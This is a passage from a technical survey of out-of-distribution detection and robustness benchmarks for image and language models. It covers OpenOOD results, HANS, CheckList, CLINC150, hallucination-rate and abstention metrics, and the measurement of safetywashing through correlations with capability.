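*OpenOOD* (2022) provided shared code and fixed datasets for 35 methods to make their results comparable. Version 1.5 extended this to 40 methods and to full-size ImageNet. It also used separate classes of anomalies for training, tuning and testing. In the first version, some anomaly classes had appeared in both training and testing, which reduced part of the problem to ordinary classification.

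OpenOOD separates near-OOD anomalies, which resemble the training data except for their class, from far-OOD anomalies, which are also a visibly different kind of image. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains other small photographs of objects, and the far group includes digits, textures and scenes. This distinction was hard to draw for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the anomaly sets by how difficult they were to detect. That grouping accounts for part of the gap between near and far results on ImageNet.

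The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and ASH removes or rescales parts of the network's features before computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
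| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | | |

ASH was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on near-OOD images with a ResNet-50, but Bitterwolf and colleagues got their best results by combining it with a vision transformer. A published AUROC may therefore not hold if the detector, network or anomalies change.

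ODIN's large advantage over MSP also disappeared on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues used a different network and tuning procedure, which may partly explain this. They also excluded two anomaly sets from the ODIN paper because artefacts in the images made detection trivial.

On near-OOD ImageNet images, the simple 2016 baseline scored only about two points below ASH. The highest score, 82.2%, came from using ASH on a network trained with AugMix. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on incidental patterns that anomalies can share.

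Contamination also lowers these near-OOD scores. SSB-hard makes up half of the ImageNet average, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of its images. If a perfect detector scored those images like in-distribution images, its AUROC on SSB-hard would be only about 79%.

### Whether a corrupted dog is an anomaly

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. Hendrycks and Gimpel counted distorted inputs as anomalies. Tajwar and colleagues cite a later study that treated unfamiliar corruptions of known classes as the meaningful anomalies. In OpenOOD, only the label matters, so a blurry photograph of a dog is still an ordinary input for a classifier that has a dog class.

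Zhang and colleagues tested this definition by adding images from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 to the ordinary inputs, a setting they call full-spectrum detection. Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, because it gave many corrupted or redrawn images of known classes anomaly scores as high as those of unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues consider this a serious fault. A person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and a system that rejects such images gains nothing from its ability to classify them.

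However, the ResNet-50 in this test classified only 54% of the enlarged set of ordinary images correctly. Some of the false alarms were probably for images that it also mislabelled. Someone relying on the system would want a warning about those, but full-spectrum AUROC counts such a warning as an error. For safety, whether the classifier mislabels an image may matter more than whether the object belongs to one of the classes it was trained on.

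### The wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better datasets and scores cannot solve the main problem, which is that a classifier's confidence and features don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate cats from dogs, and nothing in its training rewards features that separate either from an airplane. Its confidence reflects how clearly one known label fits better than the others, and its features reflect similarity in whatever respects were useful for choosing that label.

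In the simplest demonstration, a ResNet-18 learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and dogs served as the anomalies. The network classified 95% of ordinary images correctly, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Li and colleagues then measured how much useful information the features of larger networks contain. Their anomalies came from several sets, including ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as 31,807 manually curated images from 637 classes. They trained a linear classifier, called the oracle, on the features of both ordinary images and anomalies. A real detector would not have access to the anomalies. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than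 five points below 100%. They call this shortfall irreducible, meaning that no detector using the same features could avoid it. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find.

Their evidence on choosing features is more convincing. Using the anomalies to decide which combinations of features to keep improved Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the best choice for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist images. The networks' features contained useful information, but to use it, an engineer would have needed to know what the anomalies looked like.

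Confidence-based scores failed in two ways. Classifiers often gave low confidence to ordinary photographs with several valid labels, and the scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers also gave high confidence to many anomalies. Across 14 networks, scores such as MSP, energy and maximum logit missed more than 60% of anomalies on average while accepting 95% of ordinary images.

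Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, and Bayesian methods are meant to measure uncertainty that comes from too little training data. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would have none of this uncertainty, but could still be given a picture of an airplane.

A model of how common each kind of input is in the training data might seem better suited to the task. But the best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio

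$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in})}$$

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers spread around 0 and anomalies are numbers spread equally widely around 2. An accurate model of the ordinary numbers treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although −2 is almost certainly ordinary. A badly inaccurate model centred far to the left would rank larger numbers as more unusual, which is exactly the right order.

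This argument is strongest for near-OOD inputs. On far-OOD ImageNet images, ASH reached an AUROC of 95.7%, so a score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful when anomalies look very different from the training data. Measuring uncertainty about the label can also be useful in itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used MSP to find a classifier's mistakes on ordinary images, and on CIFAR-10 it separated mistakes from correct answers with an AUROC of 93%. A photograph with two valid labels may deserve a second look even if it comes from the training distribution. But measuring label uncertainty does not help with the more dangerous kind of error, where a classifier confidently labels an airplane as a cat.

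*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responded to the paper and described the two sets of findings as complementary. On a benchmark of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance, because of a mistake in building the test. The test used memos as anomalies, but the model had trained on memos, and the detector's reference set of ordinary documents still contained them. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

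The corrected tests still supported part of Li and colleagues' argument. In 19 settings, a classifier given labelled examples of the anomalies separated them with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. The difference was sometimes small, as with memos, where the labelled classifier reached 98.5% and ordinary Mahalanobis distance 93.7%. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of image datasets for the same mistake. The check flagged only one pair, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, which Balachandran attributed to the difficulty of telling the two datasets apart.

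Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should classify unusual inputs or flag them, since training for one can harm the other. Tajwar and colleagues had similarly concluded from their own results that the general problem was too broad, and they suggested narrower ones, such as detection when some examples of the likely anomalies are available.

### Detection with CLIP and other large models

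For a model like CLIP, an anomaly is a picture of something missing from the list of class names, which the engineer supplies only after training. A teapot is an anomaly if the list omits it, even though CLIP has probably trained on many captioned pictures of teapots. The usual detector is a form of MSP that applies the softmax to the similarities between the picture and each name.

Results in 2023 were mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP was much better than an ImageNet-trained classifier of the same design on far-OOD images, but neither was clearly better on near-OOD images. DINOv2, with a simple classifier trained on top, beat the ImageNet-trained one in every comparison. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP did well on their artificial images but was not competitive with ImageNet classifiers on NINCO. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet were among the most accurate classifiers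 they tested but were surprisingly poor at detecting OOD images.

Much stronger vision-language models have since replaced the CLIP versions used in these tests, so the 2023 results are a weak guide to detection in 2026. A current model can also answer in words whether a picture shows anything outside a given list, but a plain yes or no is not enough to compute a useful AUROC, which needs a score that ranks the inputs.

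Results on the older anomaly sets are also harder to interpret for models trained on large web collections, because their training data is not limited to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues advised researchers to use ImageNet-O only with models trained on those classes, since the test becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K.

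## Robustness and out-of-distribution tests for pretrained language models

A program can blur a photograph of a dog without changing its correct label, but text has no agreed equivalent of blur. Deleting one "not" from a film review can reverse its meaning, and swapping words at random soon produces sentences that nobody would write. Researchers therefore mostly tested language models under distribution shift by using existing text from a different source, or by writing new sentences to test for a particular weakness.

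Pretraining also makes it harder to tell whether test data differs from what a model was trained on. Engineers usually built the text classifiers of this period by pretraining a network to predict missing words in a very large amount of text, then fine-tuning it on a smaller set of labelled examples. If they fine-tune a model on film reviews and test it on book reviews, the book reviews are new relative to the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining text may have contained thousands of them. As with CLIP and drawings, a good score could mean that the model generalizes well or that the pretraining data included similar examples.

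### The 2020 study of pretrained Transformers

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, built a benchmark from seven English datasets. They split five of them by source, grouping Yelp restaurant reviews by type of food, Amazon reviews by product, and reading questions by news outlet. They grouped MNLI's sentence pairs by genre, such as telephone calls and letters. The task in MNLI is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. In STS-B, the task is to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, and they split it by the source of its captions and news text. They paired the other two datasets, SST-2, which has short extracts from professional film reviews, and IMDb, which has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers.

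They compared thirteen models of three kinds. The first kind, a bag-of-words model, ignores word order. Word embedding models start from a ready-made list of numbers for each word, such as word2vec or GloVe, and combine the lists by averaging them or by feeding them to a network such as an LSTM, which processes the words in sequence. The pretrained Transformers were BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa (similar to the large BERT but pretrained on more data), ALBERT, and DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT.

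The table gives scores on familiar text, then on shifted text. The older model is the DocQA system for the news questions and an LSTM with word2vec for everything else. Similarity scores are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Trained on | Shifted test | Older model | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | SST-2 | IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Film reviews | IMDb | SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
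| Similarity | Image captions | Video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Similarity | Headlines | News sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| News questions | CNN | Daily Mail | 39.0 → 29.7 | 53.2 → 46.7 | 71.5 → 72.2 |
| Restaurant reviews | American | Chinese | 88.0 → 87.2 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |
| Entailment | Telephone calls | Letters | | 81.4 → 82.3 | 89.6 → 90.0 |

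These models are long obsolete, so the results are now useful mainly for what they show about the test. The pretrained models scored higher on shifted text in every row of the table that includes an older model, but their scores did not always drop less between the training and test datasets. From SST-2 to IMDb, BERT Large lost 5.3 points, the same as an LSTM using GloVe, while a simple convolutional network lost 3.8.

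Some of the drops also have little to do with unfamiliarity. BERT Base trained on CNN questions scored more than six points lower on Daily Mail questions than on CNN questions, but training it on Daily Mail questions instead raised its score on them by only 1.5 points, to 48.2. The Daily Mail questions were harder, as Hendrycks and colleagues suspected. By the same check, unfamiliarity had a large effect on sentence similarity. An LSTM trained on the news sentences scored 46.7 on them, while one trained on headlines did no better than chance. RoBERTa scored 86.8 on the news sentences when trained on them and 75.5 when trained on headlines.

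Other shifts were very small. When the LSTM was trained on reviews of American restaurants and tested on reviews of Chinese, Italian or Japanese ones, its accuracy changed by less than two points. The shifts among Amazon reviews varied more in size. BERT Base did well when trained on one type of clothing (men's, women's or baby) and tested on another, but badly when trained on baby clothing and tested on music.

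### Size, distillation and pretraining data

Larger image networks had tended to lose less performance under a distribution shift, but Hendrycks and colleagues found no such pattern for BERT or ALBERT. When the test data changed from headlines to news sentences, BERT Large lost 24.7 points and BERT Base lost 17.1, leaving the larger model with the lower score. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, and the researchers thought its larger and more varied pretraining data was one likely reason. The quantity of data can't be the whole explanation, because the GloVe word lists came from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT's pretraining used about 3 billion.

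They also warned that distillation can reduce robustness, so anyone who compresses a model should test it on shifted text. The warning is sensible, but their accuracy results are mixed. When trained on CNN questions and tested on Daily Mail questions, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base. However, a DistilBERT trained on Daily Mail questions scored only 1.9 points higher on them than the one trained on CNN. On restaurant reviews, a DistilBERT trained on American restaurants scored about two points higher on each of the other cuisines than on American restaurants.

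Noisy data can make pretrained Transformers less robust than older models. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) found this in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, which compared ten models on datasets with some noisy examples. They then added adversarial filtering, which had helped with generalization to new distributions, but the noise also caused the filter to make mistakes.

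### Telling film reviews from other text

To test detection, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned models on SST-2 and used MSP as the detector. The anomalies came from five other English datasets, including image captions, news text and newsgroup posts about subjects such as motorcycles and space. The table gives averages over the five sets. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary film reviews that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies, so a random detector would score 95%.

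| Model | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.4% | 54.2% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| DistilBERT | 42.5% | 83.1% |
| BERT Base | 33.0% | 88.1% |
| BERT Large | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 43.0% | 88.7% |

The bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17% on the newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident on those posts than on film reviews, possibly because a long post gives such a model many weak clues to add up. The pretrained models were far better, but even BERT Large would have flagged about 305 of every 1,000 genuine reviews as out-of-distribution, which few operators would tolerate. RoBERTa had the highest AUROC but a worse false alarm rate than either size of BERT, so which detector looks best depends on the measure. Distillation seems to harm detection more than it harmed accuracy.

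### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

BERT Base lost no accuracy on MNLI when it was moved from telephone calls to letters. It may have learned what entailment is, or it may have learned a shortcut that works equally well in both genres. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) had already introduced HANS, which distinguishes these explanations by testing for three shortcut rules. The broadest rule is that a sentence entails any sentence made from its words. The second limits this to unbroken runs of words, and the third to complete grammatical units.

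"The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", but it contains every word of the second sentence, so a model that relies on word overlap will answer that it does. Such a model would do well on MNLI, where McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fit the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of the 261, 133 have a negation only in the first sentence, and a model could handle those with another shortcut, by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction.

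HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. For each rule, half the pairs fit the rule and half break it, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs common enough in MNLI for the models to have learned their grammar, and chose nouns that made every sentence plausible. They tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. The models were almost always right on pairs that fit the rules, but mostly scored below 10% on pairs that broke them.

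BERT did best on the word-overlap pairs, but its accuracy varied widely. It was 39% when the only error was giving the wrong roles to two people joined by "and", and 0% when the subject and object swapped places. Each figure comes from one template filled in 1,000 times, so the 0% reflects failure on one sentence pattern rather than 1,000 independent failures. Still, any fluent reader handles these patterns easily. Other work had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to the training data, which did little to make the model use what it had learned about grammar.

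They also suspected that any crowdsourced set of such pairs would favour the same shortcuts, whatever its genre. If so, splitting MNLI by genre changes the subject and style but leaves the shortcuts working, and the high scores on letters are weak evidence that a model understands entailment. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the failures. As with training on noise for ImageNet-C, it is unclear whether the model stopped using the shortcuts or only learned the exceptions on the test.

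### Behavioural tests, human-written cases and word swaps

HANS tests one suspected fault in one task. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a more general method from software engineering. Their tool, CheckList, helps a tester list the abilities a language system needs, such as handling negation, and generate many short test cases for each. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains its three types of test. Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort customers' messages into praise and complaints:

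- A minimum functionality test checks a simple ability. The classifier should treat "The new app isn't good" as a complaint.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter. If "My flight to Denver was late" becomes "My flight to Boston was late", the answer should stay the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer a known way. Adding "and nobody apologized" should make the message look more like a complaint.

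In one user study, the team behind an extensively tested commercial sentiment classifier found new bugs with CheckList. In another, people using CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. CheckList doesn't require assumptions about what was in the training data, so it is easier to apply to a pretrained model than a test that depends on unfamiliar text. Current tests still use the idea. AA-Symmetry, run by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, checks that a model's decision holds when someone moves or rewords the options or negates the question.

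*Adversarial NLI* (2019) collected examples from people who were trying to fool a particular model. Each writer read a passage and tried to write a statement whose relation to the passage the model would misjudge, and other people checked the label. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. For example, given a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 after four years of work, a writer might propose that construction began in the 1920s. That follows from the passage, but a model that mostly compares words could miss it. Human writers can find weaknesses that no one has listed in advance. But as Phang and colleagues pointed out, comparing models on these examples may be unfair to the model the writers were trying to fool.

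Programs can also search for inputs that a model gets wrong. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) introduced AdvGLUE, which applies 14 kinds of attack to GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. In a word-level attack on a negative film review, the program might replace "boring" with "tedious", or misspell it, and keep the change if the classifier's answer flips to positive. Crowd workers then check that the altered text is still valid. The language models of 2021 did badly on AdvGLUE, which estimates performance closer to the worst case than to the average. Hendrycks and colleagues had left such attacks out of their benchmark because they thought the attacks were often disconnected from real-world concerns.

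### Out-of-scope requests, and two kinds of unfamiliar text

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset, now usually called CLINC150, for testing whether a classifier can recognize requests that a system, such as a bank's voice assistant, doesn't support. It has requests in 150 classes, or intents, over 10 domains, plus out-of-scope requests that fit none of them. For example, if the intents include checking a balance and booking a flight, "How do I get wax out of a carpet?" is out of scope, and a classifier that must choose an intent will choose a wrong one. The classifiers tested in the paper did well on in-scope requests but struggled to identify out-of-scope ones.

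In CLINC150, a request is an anomaly if it matches none of the product's listed intents, which avoids much of the argument over what counts as one. In-scope and out-of-scope requests are both things a person might ask an assistant, so a detector has to use their meaning and can't rely on style as it could when separating film reviews from newsgroup posts.

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) generalized this difference by dividing a text's features into semantic features, which are strongly related to the label, and background features, which are not. A change from IMDb film reviews to GoodReads book reviews is mainly a background shift, because words like "best" and "beautifully" signal praise in both while most of the surrounding vocabulary changes. Text from a class missing from training, such as an out-of-scope request, is a semantic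 shift. Work on images uses similar terms. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for instance, calls the arrival of new classes semantic shift and contrasts it with covariate shift.

The distinction helps explain why two common kinds of detector succeed on different tests. A confidence-based detector uses the classifier's own certainty, as MSP does. A density-based detector uses a language model trained on the ordinary text, and scores a new text of $n$ words by how surprising its words are on average:

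$$A(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Density-based detectors do better on background shift and confidence-based ones on semantic shift. Suppose an ordinary word has a surprise of 3 and an unexpected one 9. A 20-word book review with eight unexpected words, such as "paperback" and "chapter", averages 5.4 and stands out clearly. But if the review contains "beautifully", a sentiment classifier would probably still be confident about it. A 20-word request to the assistant with only one unexpected word averages 3.3, which is well within normal variation. But if that word is the only clue to what the customer wants, no intent fits well and the classifier's confidence should fall.

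Detecting the out-of-scope request matters more for safety than detecting the book review. Like the teapot, the request has no correct answer on the list, while a sentiment classifier may handle the book review perfectly well. HANS sentences are even harder to detect. Their words and grammar are ordinary, so a density score would probably miss them, and a model that follows a shortcut may well be confident in its wrong answer.

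### BOSS and the effect of prompting

When Yuan and others introduced the BOSS benchmark in 2023, they argued that many earlier studies had used shifts too mild to be a real test, or had chosen their datasets more or less arbitrarily. The restaurant reviews in the 2020 study fit this description well. BOSS covers five tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and entailment. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large dataset for training and three for testing under a shift.

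Choosing harder datasets, however, makes it difficult to tell why performance drops. DynaSent, one of the sentiment sets in BOSS, consists of examples made to mislead models trained on standard sentiment data. A large drop on it could reflect the difficulty of the examples as much as their distance from the training data, as with the photographs in ImageNet-A. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that models with higher in-distribution scores on BOSS also tended to have higher out-of-distribution scores, much as Miller and colleagues had found with images.

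By then, people were increasingly using large language models without fine-tuning, by prompting them with an instruction and perhaps a few examples. This undermined the design of the earlier tests. A BERT classifier fine-tuned on SST-2 has a definite training distribution for its task, so researchers can compare its performance on familiar and unfamiliar reviews. A prompted model has no task-specific training set, which leaves only its pretraining data as a reference distribution, and the developer often keeps that data private. It may also include the test.

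Researchers have mostly assumed that their test sets are out-of-distribution for the models they study. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states this assumption openly. *aiXamine* (2025) includes a test of 9,592 sentences based on SST-2, some with words replaced by older forms, such as "do" by "doth", and others paraphrased into a different style. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can judge sentiment in an odd style. But a model trained on much of the web has surely processed a lot of Shakespeare, so a high score is not good evidence of how it would handle language that was not in its training data.

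### Knowing when not to answer

A general chatbot has no list of intents, so almost any request is in scope and a detector of foreign inputs has little to flag. The nearest current equivalent is a test of whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. One such test is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It has 3,000 open questions about facts in fields such as law, health and software, and models answer them without search or other tools. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer:

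$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In autumn 2026, leading models differed widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra, so answering many questions correctly and avoiding wrong guesses on the rest are evidently separate skills.

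Abstention is quite different from detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A question about the date of a minor court ruling may look exactly like thousands of questions in the training data, so a density-based detector would not flag it, but the model may still be unable to answer it. Conversely, a film review in mock Shakespearean English is unusual text, but a model that can interpret it correctly should answer. Abstention is closer to the other task in Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, which was to use a classifier's confidence to find its mistakes on ordinary images.

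The set of unknown questions also depends on the model. An anomaly test uses the same anomalies for every detector, but a model's hallucination rate is calculated only on the questions it did not answer correctly. A model that answers more questions correctly has a smaller and probably more obscure set left, so the rates are hard to compare directly.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, so Artificial Analysis publishes a net score as well. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the October 2026 version, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22 questions in 100 wrong and declined or partly answered about 10. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies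 that it got about 59 right and four or five wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if wrong answers do little harm, but Carbon is better if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

The two measures can even pull in opposite directions. If a wrong answer costs $c$ times what a right one earns, a model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only when

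$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The net score sets $c$ to 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it answers them all, its net score is about 20, which is better than the zero for declining them all, but its hallucination rate is 100%. A doctor checking a dose might want $c$ to be 9 or more, and should then want the model to decline to answer unless it is at least 90% sure. Neither published number shows how a model would behave if instructed to do that.

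Developers can change this behaviour considerably from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points. Artificial Analysis then removed the easiest questions, so the later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the behaviour got worse again. The new version includes a check for memorized questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

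OpenAI reported a far lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra. Its launch announcement first gave 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. The gap between 2% and 51% almost certainly comes from different questions and a different definition of hallucination, so a hallucination rate means little unless readers know both.

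## Whether higher scores meant safer models or only more capable ones

The best reported accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from about 2% in 2019 to 84% in 2020, largely because engineers had trained a bigger network on 300 million extra images. They were building a better classifier, and the robustness score rose as a by-product. If most gains on these benchmarks arose that way, rising scores would be weak evidence of progress on safety in particular.

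### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, illustrated the problem by comparing three models. A researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety metric. Model B has a better safety score than A but the same general capabilities, meaning roughly its accuracy and reasoning on ordinary tasks. Model C is better than A on both. For example, A might classify 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly and detect anomalies with an AUROC of 80%, while B scores 76% and 85%, and C scores 82% and 85%. Someone who sees only the safety score cannot tell B from C.

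Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's extra capability a capabilities externality, a side effect of the attempt to improve safety. They don't treat it as bad in itself. A more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage if someone uses it maliciously, so C's effect on overall safety is harder to judge than B's.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, defines the related term "differential safety progress" as technical improvement that raises a system's safety properties disproportionately, relative to its other attributes. Model B fits this definition, but Model C may not if any classifier with 82% accuracy would have reached an AUROC of 85% anyway.

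Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report a method's effect on both the safety metric and an ordinary measure, such as ImageNet accuracy. DeepAugment and AugMix together improved ResNet-50's robustness on ImageNet-R but left its error on clean photographs about the same. Pretraining raises both robustness and accuracy, so its safety gain is not separate from a gain in capability. Hendrycks had co-written an earlier paper that recommended pretraining for its effect on robustness.

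Their own example is a plot of anomaly detection performance against ImageNet accuracy. Among ordinary models, detection improves as accuracy rises. One method improves both, but its gain in detection is only what the higher accuracy would predict. Another improves detection without substantially changing accuracy. They concluded that work on anomaly detection can improve the balance between safety and capability.

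Detectors that use an already trained classifier are the clearest examples of gains that are separate from capability. ASH beat MSP by more than ten points on far-OOD images, and a better classifier can't explain the difference because both used the same ResNet-50. Gains from Outlier Exposure can also be separate from capability, but the method can weaken another safety property, robustness, by making a network less accurate on shifted images of known classes.

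### How Ren and colleagues measured the overlap

Ren and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure. For language models it has three steps:

1. Collect every model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each benchmark on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted sum of those scores along which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capabilities score.
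3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by a safety benchmark, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

If $B$ is the table of scaled scores, with one row per model, and $v$ is the list of weights, then

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (Bv)_i$$

A Spearman correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, the correlation is 90%. For 26 chat models, the single capabilities score captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks, so one number summarized them fairly well. For image models, Ren and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score.

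They compared their results with the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 67.5%, and counted correlations below 40% as low. They reversed safety metrics where necessary so that a positive correlation means more capable models look safer.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 97.9% | 63 standard image models |
| Gradient-based attacks on ImageNet | −41.8% | 63 adversarially trained image models and an ordinary ResNet-50 |
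| Calibration on ImageNet, RMS error | 15.2% | Standard image models |
| Calibration on ImageNet, Brier score | 98.5% | Standard image models |
| Adversarial NLI | 81.5% | 26 chat models |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 26 chat models |

For the two calibration figures, the main text gives 44 image models, but the appendix lists only 27.

### ImageNet-A and attacks on images

Hendrycks and Basart had helped build ImageNet-A, so the 97.9% figure is partly a finding about their own work. The 63 models range from a tiny vision transformer to large versions of DINOv2, and include several ResNet-50s with special training such as AugMix. ImageNet-A ranks these models almost exactly as ImageNet does, so for comparing current image models it is close to a second capability test.

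Early networks, however, all scored about 2% on ImageNet-A despite large differences in ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues concede that such benchmarks may have measured something distinct from capability in earlier models. The correlation they report depends on the models tested as well as the benchmark, so it can change with a different set of models.

The figure for gradient-based attacks needs more careful interpretation. These attacks use the classifier's gradients to find the small pixel changes that mislead it most. Fifty-one of the 63 adversarially trained models are versions of four architectures, trained against attacks of different sizes. Stronger adversarial training usually raises accuracy under attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so models that differ mainly in the strength of this training will tend to show a negative correlation.

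So the −41.8% does not mean that better classifiers are generally easier to attack, and it isn't directly comparable with the 97.9% because the two figures come from different sets of models. Ren and colleagues are probably still right that this kind of robustness is separate from capability. Under an attack of the size Ren and colleagues used, ordinary classifiers get almost nothing right, however accurate they are on clean photographs. Adversarial training improves their robustness but somewhat lowers their accuracy on clean photographs. This fits the description of model B better than any ImageNet-A result does.

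### One property, two metrics

A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Whether calibration improves with capability depends almost entirely on the formula. Let $c$ be a model's confidence and $a_c$ the share of its answers at that confidence that are right. Ren and colleagues split the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, into two terms:

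$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\left[(a_c - c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[a_c(1 - a_c)\right]$$

The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two terms. The first measures miscalibration, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A classifier that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24. A classifier that is always 95% confident but right only 85% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.1275, or about 0.14.

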